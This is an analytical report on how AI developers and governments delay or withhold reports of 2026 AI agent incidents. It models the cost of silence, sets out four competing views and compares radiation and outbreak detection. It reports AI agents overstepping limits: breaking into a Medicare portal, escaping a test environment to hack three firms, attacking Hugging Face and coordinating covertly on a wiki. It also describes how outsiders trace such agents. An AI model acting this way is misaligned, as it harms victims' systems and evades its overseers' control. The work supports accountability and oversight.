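# Ambiguity, plausible deniability and delayed reporting of AI incidents

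## What incident notification is and what silence costs

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. The company reported it on 10 September, in an email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public.

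The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that works through a task in many steps, such as running code, opening websites or logging in to services, without a person approving each one. This agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out the agent's instructions and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

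Incident notification means telling another state, a regulator or an affected party that a dangerous event has happened. The email of 10 September was a notification. A developer can notify those parties without making the incident public. In May 2026 the testing firm Irregular put Google's Gemini model through an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually in a closed environment that imitates the real world. Irregular had left an internet connection open by mistake, and Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. Google learned of this in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, and said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. The public heard in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

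Delay is the time between learning of an event and reporting it, whatever the reason. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email, but OpenAI's security team may not have known about the break-in for about the first 54, which leaves a delay of at least 29 days. Published figures on slow disclosure often combine the time before discovery with the delay after it. The company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of 59 public incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) gives the median time to disclosure for these incidents as 70 days. Manifold counts from the agent's first action, so the figure is a poor measure of how long anyone waited to report an incident they knew about.

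Concealment is deliberately withholding or falsifying what is known about an event. From outside, a month of concealment looks the same as a month of honest checking. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised to Australia and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. By that account, the month was a delay rather than concealment. An outsider who doubted the account would need to know what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another in August.

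Plausible deniability is the ability to deny an event, responsibility for it or knowledge of it in a way that nobody can refute, even if nobody believes the denial.

### Who can stay silent

The developer is usually the first to have something to report, and it can withhold it from everyone, including its own government. A government that has learned of an event can also withhold it from other states or its own public. The Australian documents show a mild form of this. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and in the meantime the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". A developer and its government can also both stay silent, when the company tells its government but neither tells the country whose systems the agent entered.

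Governments come second in this order because whoever runs an agent normally holds the logs. A log is a stored record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions and, where the developer keeps it, of the reasoning the model wrote down as it worked. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the 2026 incidents, that the organisation operating the agent therefore controls the record, how it is labelled and the timing of any disclosure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected user reports of deceptive AI behaviour from the platform X, concluded that the true rate was almost certainly higher than its data suggested, but could not tell by how much without developers' internal monitoring data.

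The dependence has exceptions. A state can run its own tests and keep its own logs, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The victim also has records, though only of what happened on its own machines. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are published and anyone can run it on their own computers, the developer may have nothing to hand over, because any logs belong to whoever ran it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model, so that no single party sees all of them.

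Before a state can warn another about an incident inside a large developer, it must hear about the incident from the company. The United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel in September 2026. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the two settle on a threshold for notifying each other, as states already do under treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) outlines a domestic system in which developers would write down, before releasing a model, the argument that it poses no threat to national security. They would then notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened a claim in that argument.

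### What an outsider has to establish

Before anyone can punish a developer or a state for knowing about an incident and keeping quiet, an outsider has to establish four things.

In the Medicare case, the agency began its checks only after reading OpenAI's email, and it took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in the portal. Without the email, there might have been no investigation.

A company that finds an intruder in its network must still work out whether the intruder was an AI agent or a person. If it was an AI agent, the company must then find out which model it ran on, who was operating it and from which country.

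People can agree on what happened and still dispute whether the party had to report it. Google said openly that the Gemini intrusions did not warrant disclosure, because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised its mistake. Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such break-outs, and no break-out so far that clearly meets the definition in California's law.

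It can be hard to establish that the responsible party knew about an incident, because an organisation can hold the facts for months before anyone reads them. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a party counts as knowing only once someone has examined the records, it can avoid knowing by leaving them unexamined. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes that states notify their legislatures of certain AI operations, concedes that its own scheme has this problem. Where the duty to notify begins with the state's own finding, an executive can avoid the duty by declining to make that finding.

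Proof that an organisation knew about an incident often has to come from insiders, who have reason to hesitate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation was a deterrent in over 40 per cent of the cases.

A party can plausibly deny that an event happened, that it played a part, or that it knew. Whether the event was reportable is usually a dispute about wording, which a party can argue in public without denying anything.

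### The formula

The four points combine into a rough expression for what a silent party risks:

**cost of silence = P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(classified) × P(knowledge shown) × penalty**

Each probability P assumes that outsiders have already completed the previous step. For example, P(traced) is the chance that they find the source of an event they have noticed. The penalty is everything that follows from exposure, including fines, lost contracts, sanctions and lost trust. An organization gains by staying silent when the product is smaller than what it would lose by reporting now.

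Small doubts at each step compound quickly. If outsiders have a 90 per cent chance at each step, the chance of getting through all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. At 50 per cent a step, it is about 0.06. To make silence the worse choice, the penalty must be greater than the cost of reporting divided by the chance of getting through all four steps.

| Chance at each step | Chance of all four | Penalty needed, in multiples of the cost of reporting |
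|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 123 |

The overall probability can be low even if outsiders are likely to succeed at most of the steps. If they have a 0.9 chance at each of three steps and a 0.1 chance at the fourth, their chance of succeeding at all four is about 0.07, close to what it would be if each step were a coin toss. A party that wants to stay silent safely therefore needs only one step, which can be any of the four, where outsiders nearly always fail.

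*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) similarly describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel in which the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, and the record must reach someone who reports it. According to the paper, the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) applies a set of criteria for international escalation to ten real and constructed incidents and finds a comparable dependence on earlier steps. If nobody holds the data or nobody has defined the harm, later thresholds never come into play, however well they are drafted. Neither paper tries to measure the consequences of silence, but both support the idea that a failure early in the sequence cannot be repaired later.

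The probabilities are conditional, so one piece of evidence can settle several steps at once. Suppose outsiders notice only half of all incidents, but always because an employee leaks the complete log and the related emails. Tracing, classification and knowledge are then close to certain, and the product is about 0.5 instead of 0.06. The low figures in the table apply where outsiders must establish each step separately from fragmentary evidence.

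*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a formal study of when misreporting is worthwhile, gives a condition for how likely exposure must be to deter it, which also applies to silence. Let V be what a party gains if its false report passes, L what it loses if a check exposes the report, and p the chance of exposure. Leaving aside the effort of preparing the report, lying is no longer worthwhile once p(V + L) is at least V. For a silent developer, V is the cost of reporting that it avoids. If exposed, it bears that cost after all, plus a sanction L, so the "penalty" in the formula above corresponds to V + L. If the sanction equals the cost of reporting, p must be at least one half. If the sanction is nine times as large, one tenth is enough. Detection can therefore be far from perfect and still keep people honest, provided the sanction is heavy and is actually imposed.

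The other side of the comparison, what a developer loses by reporting, is easier to change. Reporting can currently do a developer serious harm. OpenAI reported the July 2026 attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A report may also give away trade secrets, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) names that worry as a cause of under-reporting. It gives European aviation as a counterexample, where certain occurrences must by law be reported, but identifying details are removed and those who report are not blamed. In the formula, such protection reduces what a developer loses by reporting, so silence can stop being the better choice even if outsiders get no better at detecting incidents.

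### Where the formula falls short

The formula counts a penalty only after full proof, and in practice people act on less. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what his office calls "at least 80 cyber incidents", as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI answers that it investigated thoroughly, published its findings and notified the organisations affected. Defending the suit costs money whatever the outcome. (As an example it cuts both ways, since OpenAI had itself published a report on the attack at the centre of the case. Part of this is a cost of having spoken.)

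Between states, suspicion may be worse than proof. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure. A government that has traced such an intrusion to its rival may retaliate before learning whether anyone there knew about it. A fuller formula would therefore add the chance of suspicion without proof, multiplied by the harm others would do in response. This second term can grow as the evidence becomes more ambiguous.

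Exposure can also come late, so the probabilities have to cover the whole period in which evidence might surface. A 5 per cent chance of exposure each year becomes about 40 per cent over ten years. Old AI incidents have already come to light late. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how the research group Transluce, working from public traces that the developer did not control, moved the earliest known agent activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March. But a penalty ten years away matters little to an executive or a minister who expects to have left by then. A party can also delay its report, so the choice on any given day is often between reporting today and reporting next month.

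The last difficulty is that nobody can use the published cases to estimate how likely an unreported incident is to become public. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, which gives a rate because the institute also counted the uneventful runs. For incidents inside companies, outsiders can count the unreported ones that later came out, but they don't know how many stayed secret.

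## Four views on whether AI makes silence cheap

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents stays secret, so people who followed the same events in 2026 could disagree about how easy it is to stay silent. Some argued that developers can keep most incidents to themselves. Others looked for stray agents on the open web and found them. OpenAI said it reported late because it needed time to check the facts. A fourth view is that AI differs less than it seems to from radiation and disease, which states have kept quiet about before.

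### Silence is unusually cheap

This argument begins with who holds the records and decides who else may read them. Daniel Stone (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that AI companies hold "almost all the evidence an affected organization needs" to understand an incident. He argues that this gives the companies power over how the victim responds and lets them obscure their own liability. Without a verifiable account of what happened, a victim cannot work out its costs. When Stone asked what the Medicare breach had cost in staff time and outside help, nobody could tell him.

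Custody matters most when the victim hasn't noticed anything. An agent that copies a file leaves the original in place, and its requests may look like any others in the server's records. The developer may then be the only party that knows something happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

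Shakeel Hashim's *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (2026) extends the argument to unreported incidents. He writes that there could be dozens more from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or others, and "we may have no idea". Hashim points out that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed several incidents and published a reporting framework that "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain", but did not disclose the Australian breach, although it had already emailed the agency about it.

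Hashim's "dozens" could include incidents that companies have not found themselves. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, Anthropic discovered three intrusions by its models only when it reviewed its evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. A large number of unknown incidents would show that a company that did find one could expect nobody else to find it. It would not by itself show that silence is cheap, because a company that has not found an incident is not staying silent about it.

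The law adds little to the penalty for staying silent. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Stone concludes that disclosure must be a legal duty. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, gives the same rationale in general terms: governments know much less than companies about the technology and its risks, and companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events.

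### AI events leak

An agent that does harm on the internet has to send requests to servers its developer does not own, and those servers may record them. The agent may also leave behind any account or access key it needed. Agents that want to cooperate must write messages where other agents can read them, and people can often read them too. The developer can keep its own logs private but cannot delete the records on other people's computers.

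Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they were searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity when they found agents using a German wiki. Within hours of their report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that it had not mentioned. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused.

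Some agents were careless about the traces they left. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested one news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded these requests, which contained the agents' queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key.

The formula for the cost of silence treats each incident separately, but with this way of searching, one discovery gives searchers names and phrases they can use to look for the next. A developer that has kept five incidents quiet may therefore find all five at risk once somebody exposes a sixth. The holders of this view would expect silence to become more dangerous as more incidents become known.

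Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, make the case for doing such searches systematically. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source intelligence, which means investigation from publicly available material, and drew up a list of 12 observable traces. They would give priority to three methods:

- collecting the conversations with AI systems that users post in public;
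- combining records of internet addresses, security certificates and hosting to spot a system that makes unexpected connections or copies itself;
- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does.

The specialists considered an agent's output more revealing than its timing. They thought an agent was most likely to give itself away by doing far more than its task required, or by pursuing a trivial aim with the sophistication of state hackers.

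Bollinger and colleagues call detection of this kind only "partially feasible". Outsiders cannot see many of the most telling traces, such as a company's internal records of how a model is running, and public material alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The researchers claim in their summary that none of the three methods depends on the leading AI companies' cooperation, but in their table they rate the chance of spotting unexpected connections or copying as low unless a regulator can obtain non-public data. Agents running entirely on local machines would leave even less evidence for outsiders to find.

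Finding an agent does not always reveal who runs it. According to Axios, the volunteers working with Wiedermann-Möller linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this lacks independent confirmation. For most of the sites, they could not tell which company, if any, was running the agents. If a company was running them, it could still plausibly deny it, even though the activity is no longer secret.

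### The contrast with older hazards is overdrawn

This position is a reconstruction and is not attributed to a named author. On this view, a radiation release or an outbreak leaves physical evidence and an AI incident may leave none, but the difference matters little. States have denied radiation releases and outbreaks despite such evidence. A detector across the border can register fallout, but its readings do not show what the government responsible knew at the time. Similarly, the presence of patients in a hospital does not prove that a health ministry had identified the disease and decided to say nothing.

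The rules for disease can support the same argument. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting health emergencies, a state must report any occurrence of smallpox or SARS, however few the cases, as Gomez and colleagues note. If visible patients were enough to make governments speak, the treaty would hardly need such a rule. (The rule also buys time against diseases that spread quickly, so it is weak evidence of mistrust.)

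The last step of the formula, showing that the responsible party knew, may even be easier for AI incidents. A developer's logs and its staff's messages about them are dated, while an official who hears of an outbreak by telephone may leave no record. Suppose outsiders have a 0.95 chance of noticing a radiation release, 0.8 of tracing it, 0.9 of classifying it and 0.1 of showing that the government knew, and that the chances for an AI incident are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. These figures are invented, but both products come to about 0.07. On these numbers, silence would be about equally safe in both cases, for the government because its knowledge is hard to prove, and for the developer mainly because the incident is hard to notice, trace and classify.

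The 0.9 assumes that investigators obtain the developer's records, which Stone doubts. The position is also weak because physical evidence can prompt others to ask questions whatever the responsible government says, and if most past denials collapsed within days, the evidence had that effect. The position holds up only if denials lasted or did little harm to those who made them.

The objection is only to the word "unusually", so a person could hold this view and still agree with Stone and Hashim that AI developers can stay silent with few consequences for themselves.

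### Most delay is honest

OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the Medicare breach after finding it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry that the company wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. He added that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

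The best argument for this view is the size of the search. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI is reviewing tests that go back to November 2025. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data, enough to fill tens of thousands of ordinary laptops. According to company figures reported by Information Age, it uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Even after reviewers find a suspicious run, the developer's logs may show an attempted break-in but not whether it worked, because some of the evidence is on the victim's server. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents, and a false alarm would have sent their security staff looking for an intruder who was never there.

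Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying in a statement that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour that appears while companies train, evaluate or deploy models.

People with less reason to hide the breach behaved similarly. A minister's office asked whether Services Australia had brought in the country's AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because the first effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt", according to released messages reported by Information Age.

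Kwon has since given up part of the position. He told the same inquiry that it is better "to inform even with partial information", and that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. He credited the speed to live monitoring of models during tests, so some of the improvement came from finding incidents sooner rather than checking them faster. Still, if OpenAI can notify a victim before it understands an incident, it could have done so in August, so the delay may have been unnecessary even if it was honest.

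The time needed for checking also explains only delays that end in a report. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about its agents' use of the wiki, and the public learned of it from outside researchers. Reuters reports that the company maintains it acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. That answer depends on which incidents were relevant, not on how long checking takes.

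### Where the views part

The four positions lead to different expectations on six points. Few people who hold these positions have stated their expectations explicitly, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Point | Silence is unusually cheap | AI events leak | The contrast is overdrawn | Most delay is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Victims seldom notice before the developer tells them | Outsiders find many incidents first, and more with each discovery | Physical hazards are easier to notice, but states deny them anyway | Developers notice late too, so much of the lost time comes before discovery |
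| Tracing | Outsiders cannot name the developer until it confirms | Reused names, keys and addresses lead back to the developer | Origins stay in dispute for older hazards as well | Developers confirm their part once they have checked |
| Classifying | The developer chooses the mildest label | The agents' own messages reveal what they were doing | States also choose mild labels for leaks and outbreaks | Early labels turn out too mild about as often as too severe |
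| Custody of records | Developers limit what investigators can read | Copies on other machines are often enough | States control the decisive records in older cases too | Developers share records when their review allows |
| Proof of knowledge | It comes from insiders or not at all | Public traces date the event but rarely the developer's knowledge | Dated digital records make it easier than for older hazards | Internal messages show staff checking facts |
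| Wording of duties | Companies use every gap in the definition | It matters less, because exposure comes anyway | Clear duties do not stop a determined state | Clear rules shorten delays, because companies were unsure what to do |

Stone and Hashim can accept most of what the searchers found about noticing and tracing agents. Outsiders might discover many agents and still fail to identify the companies behind them. To support their case, the searchers therefore need to trace agents to companies as well as add websites to their list.

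An incident is harder to classify when several companies contributed to the same agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and a user who gave it the task. Each can blame another without lying. One mild label is weak evidence of a company's motives, but a long series of early labels that all turned out too mild would make honest error less likely.

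The dispute over custody has already reached Congress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment from OpenAI. METR (2026) states that its inquiry concentrated on one week in July and left out both OpenAI's own investigation and earlier incidents from training. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused anything. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he requested. The narrow scope is also consistent with the honest explanation, since it is normal for an inquiry that has to finish within weeks, but a later refusal to widen it would not be.

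The technology news site TNW points out that the German case lacks a timeline of when OpenAI learned of the wiki activity, what it did next and why it judged as it did. Such a timeline is needed to prove what the company knew and to establish whether people were checking or waiting. Agent messages on public websites cannot replace it, however many there are.

Stone's side and OpenAI's agree that clearer duties would bring more reports, but today's duties are far from clear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies 27 provisions on serious incidents, of which only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Australia plans to introduce a mandatory reporting bill in 2027. Once such a law is in force, companies should meet the deadline even for embarrassing incidents if they had only been unsure what to report, but will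 probably argue that those incidents fall outside the definition if they had been choosing silence.

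## How radiation leaks and outbreaks are noticed, and how states have denied them

Governments have had mixed success in denying radiation releases and outbreaks, and whether AI incidents are easier to keep quiet depends partly on that record. The Soviet Union hid the Chernobyl explosion from other countries for less than three days, but its false explanation of a 1979 anthrax outbreak lasted about thirteen years. When a radioactive cloud crossed Europe in 2017, every country denied being the source, and more than two years later none had taken responsibility.

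### Detecting a radiation release

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. Moscow time on 26 April 1986. Fallout set off alarms at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden about 56 hours later, and the Soviet government announced the accident about 12 hours after that.

A monitoring station pumps air through a filter, often for a week at a time, and a laboratory then measures the gamma rays coming from the dust on the filter. Each radioactive isotope (a variant of a chemical element with its own number of neutrons) emits rays at particular energies, so the laboratory can work out which isotopes the dust contains. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) reports that European laboratories can typically detect concentrations as low as 0.1 to 10 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre. A becquerel is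 one atomic decay per second, so the lower figure is equivalent to one decay per second in ten million cubic metres of air. Scientists at laboratories in 22 countries alert one another directly through an informal network called the Ring of Five.

The mixture of isotopes narrows the kind of accident. A damaged reactor releases many fission products, the atoms left over when uranium or plutonium splits. If monitors detect only one element, it probably came from a plant where chemists had already begun separating these products, or from a manufactured source such as those used in hospitals.

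Two isotopes of the same element can also serve as a clock. Half of any quantity of ruthenium-103 decays in 39.3 days, while ruthenium-106 takes 371.8 days. The ratio of the first to the second therefore falls at a known rate after the fuel leaves the reactor:

**R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/44)**

R₀ is the ratio on the day the reactor stops irradiating the fuel, t is the number of days since then, and the 44 comes from the two half-lives (1/39.3 − 1/371.8 is about 1/44). In the 2017 cloud, Masson and colleagues measured an average ratio of 0.00027. They compared it with the ratios expected for fuel from standard power reactors and concluded that the fuel was 530 to 590 days old. In the formula, a starting ratio of about 1.85 gives 560 days. The measured ratio was uncertain by a third, but an error of that size shifts the age by less than four weeks because the ratio halves every 44 days. Investigators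 can use the ratio to date the fuel's last day in the reactor, but they have to date the release itself from the air filters.

To locate a release, meteorologists can start from a station that caught the cloud and run a weather model backwards to see where the air had been. They can also try out many possible sources, each with its own place, date and quantity. For each one, a model calculates what every station should have measured. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* describes a version of this method that scores each candidate by the squares of its errors, roughly:

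**error = Σ (measured concentration − calculated concentration)²**

The sum runs over all the measurements, and the candidate with the smallest error is the best estimate of the source. The estimate can be no more precise than the measurements allow. In autumn 2011, several European stations found iodine-131 in the air. As *Numerical simulations of atmospheric dispersion of iodine-131 by different models* recounts, backward calculations pointed to Central Europe but could not narrow down the location further because each air sample covered too long a period. The search ended on 17 November, when Hungary's nuclear regulator reported a release that it blamed on a badly operated filtration system.

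### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106. Most European laboratories change their air filters on Mondays, and by the end of the day colleagues in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway had found it too. The highest reading, 176 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre, came from Zimnicea in Romania. That was harmless, but nobody had detected the isotope in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. On 7 October the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked 43 member states for their data and for any known source, but none of them named a source.

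Dozens of stations in Romania measured the air over periods of about ten hours. Many of them detected the cloud at the same time across a front some 600 kilometres wide, so it must have travelled a long way and spread out as it went. It then moved west, passing most places within one to three days. Masson and colleagues traced the air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September back across Ukraine and Russia. Some of it had passed within about 500 metres of the ground near Mayak between the evening of 25 September and noon the next day. Mayak is a complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium.

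Saunier, Didier and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, tried out possible sources without knowing the place or size of the release in advance. They also concluded that it came from the southern Urals, where Mayak was the best fit among the nuclear plants, and that most of it occurred on 26 September. Their calculated concentrations were within a factor of five of 72 per cent of the measurements. That would be poor accuracy in a laboratory, but the measured values ranged over several powers of ten.

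Both teams estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels). Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) report in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* that the international commission Russia later convened agreed on a lower figure of roughly 100. By comparison, an explosion at the Russian reprocessing plant Tomsk-7 in 1993 released about half a terabecquerel of the same isotope.

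Hopp and colleagues also identified the kind of fuel the ruthenium came from. Fuel used to make weapons plutonium stays in a reactor only briefly, and most of the atoms that split in it are uranium. Power-station fuel stays in longer and builds up plutonium, which by the end makes up more than half of the splitting atoms. This leaves a different mix of stable ruthenium isotopes. The ruthenium on a Vienna air filter that had caught the cloud matched spent fuel from Russian-designed power reactors, while four filters from before and after the cloud contained only natural ruthenium. Many countries run such reactors, but few have a plant that reprocesses the fuel.

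Mayak's work for SOX, a physics experiment in Italy, could also explain an accident. The plant had agreed to make a very strong source of cerium-144, which decays quickly, so it may have had to use unusually fresh and therefore very radioactive fuel. Georg Steinhauser, one of the lead researchers on the 2019 study, told Physics Today that reprocessing plants normally wait at least four years before they handle spent fuel (*Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, 2019). The fuel behind the cloud was less than two years old.

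### Russia's denial and what it cost

On 9 October, the regional authorities of Chelyabinsk, where Mayak lies, and neighbouring Sverdlovsk ruled out a release. On 20 November, Russia's own weather service said it had found the isotope in the southern Urals. According to DW's *Radioactivity source narrowed down* (2017), the highest level at one station was 986 times that of the previous month. Air does not normally contain the isotope, so reports that called this 986 times the usual background were mistaken. The state nuclear corporation Rosatom, which owns Mayak, then said none of its sites had had an incident in September or October. The environmental group Bellona (2017) reports that President Putin's administration also repeatedly denied that the ruthenium came from Mayak.

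In a statement, Mayak Production Association gave reasons that outsiders could check, including that a reprocessing accident would have released dozens of other isotopes along with the ruthenium. But some of the ruthenium turns into a gas during reprocessing, so it can escape without the other products.

Mayak also pointed out that readings were extremely high in Romania, 3,000 kilometres away. That was true, but Romania's filters had run for hours, while most filters elsewhere had run for days. If a cloud passes in 11 hours and the filter runs for a week, the clean air during the rest of the week reduces the average to about a fifteenth of the level in the cloud. When Masson and colleagues corrected for this, Romania no longer stood out.

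Mayak also said that it had not separated ruthenium from spent fuel for many years. Even if true, this did not rule out the accident that outsiders suspected, in which ruthenium escaped as an unwanted by-product of making cerium. Rosatom addressed the cerium work directly in 2019. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* quotes it as saying that from August to November 2017 the work had involved only a concentrate with "barely detectable traces" of ruthenium-106.

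In December 2017 Russian officials suggested that a satellite carrying a ruthenium battery had burned up, but no space organisation had lost such a satellite. A satellite would also have left more ruthenium high in the atmosphere than near the ground, and stations found less at higher altitudes. On a Bulgarian peak at 2,925 metres, the concentration was about a tenth of that at a nearby lower station.

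The soil around Mayak is the best evidence on Russia's side. Leonid Bolshov, who chaired the commission, told Physics Today that measurements there showed little contamination. A French group took eight samples in December 2017, all at least about 16 kilometres from the plant. Only one showed notable contamination, and it came from the west-southwest, the direction in which the cloud would have left. Masson and colleagues concede that the level is lower than one might expect from a major release and does not settle the matter. Measurements inside the site might have settled it. The European regulators' group ENSREG says in *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* that it asked about the possibility of making them, but the request "did not receive a positive answer".

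The commission met in January and April 2018 and reached no conclusion. According to Jean-Luc Lachaume, a French member, all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region, but the Russians disagreed.

Outsiders therefore noticed the cloud within about a week, traced it to a region and very probably to a plant, and worked out what sort of material had escaped. They have not shown what anyone at Mayak knew. The nearest thing to evidence of that is a December 2017 email, seen by a journalist, in which the leaders of SOX told colleagues that "unexpected problems" had occurred while Mayak was purifying the cerium. Those problems need not have included a leak. Steinhauser suspects a fire or explosion, though Physics Today mentions a pinhole in a pipe, which staff might have missed. Rosatom has argued that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have triggered alarms at the plant and been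 detectable in employees, and says that an independent laboratory checked 250 employees and found nothing. If the release did happen at Mayak, that argument would make it hard to claim later that nobody noticed.

Russia seems to have suffered very little for the denial. The SOX experiment was cancelled in February 2018 because Mayak could not make a source to the required specification, and an admission would not have changed that. No government appears to have imposed sanctions over the cloud, and the doses were too low to harm anyone, so there were no victims to sue. Lachaume thought the accident would rate 4 or 5 on the IAEA's seven-level scale, on which the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 was a 5. But the agency does not rate an event until the country where it happened reports it, so the denial also spared Russia the rating. Nobody has measured the remaining harm, which is damage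 to trust.

### How an outbreak comes to light

An outbreak usually becomes visible when several people with the same unusual illness see a doctor. The doctor may tell a health authority or first ask colleagues elsewhere whether they have seen anything similar. The Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, or ProMED, circulates reports from doctors, local observers and the press after experts have reviewed them. HealthMap and Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network collect news and other online reports in many languages. An outbreak can therefore become known even if the health ministry says nothing, provided local doctors and journalists are free to write about it.

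Outbreaks can be noticed when infected people travel abroad. SARS, a severe lung disease, began in southern China on 16 November 2002, and Beijing reported 300 cases to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, 87 days later. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* recounts that an infected physician travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong later that month and infected residents and international travellers. The disease eventually reached 29 countries. Once patients are in foreign hospitals, the government where the outbreak began can no longer keep it secret, but by then the disease has spread.

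Genetic sequencing can link cases that doctors would not otherwise connect. Laboratories sequence the pathogen from several patients, and if the sequences are nearly identical, the patients probably share a recent source. Mutations build up at a roughly known rate, so the number of differences between the sequences gives an approximate date for their common ancestor. Comparing the pathogen's genome with stored sequences shows its closest known relatives. The genome usually cannot show how the pathogen reached its first patient.

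Even good laboratories need to know which findings to compare. In 2009 a new influenza virus appeared in both Mexico and California. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that no single finding in either country was exceptional, because the flu season was just ending, and that recognizing the virus could have taken longer if the two countries had not communicated. Faster testing in California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, but that would still have been too late to contain the virus.

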